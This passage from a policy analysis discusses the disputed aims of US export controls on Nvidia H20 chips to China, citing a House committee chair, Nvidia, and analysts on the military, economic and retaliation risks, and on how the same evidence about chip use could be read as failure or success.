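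People also disagree about what export controls are for. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee, granted that H20 sales would spread US technology and bring in revenue for research, Nextgov/FCW reports. But he opposed them because he thought the controls were mainly meant to keep American components from strengthening China's military. In his letter to Lutnick, he proposed allowing only chips slightly better than those China can make itself. Nvidia told The National (2025) that the H20 "does not enhance anyone's military capabilities" and helps the US win over developers worldwide. In *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, Horowitz worries that a military contest could reach a crisis sooner than the contest for markets.

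Leicht describes a choice between a narrow policy against frontier AI and a broad one that also limits China's economic growth. A ban on inference chips would signal the broad policy, and China might respond with sabotage, new limits on rare materials or a harder line on Taiwan. Someone who accepts that H20s speed up reinforcement learning could still favour selling them to avoid that risk.

Officials with different goals can draw opposite conclusions from the same measurement. If Chinese developers used H20s heavily for rollouts, an official trying to slow frontier training would call the sales a failure, while one trying to keep those developers on CUDA would call them a success.
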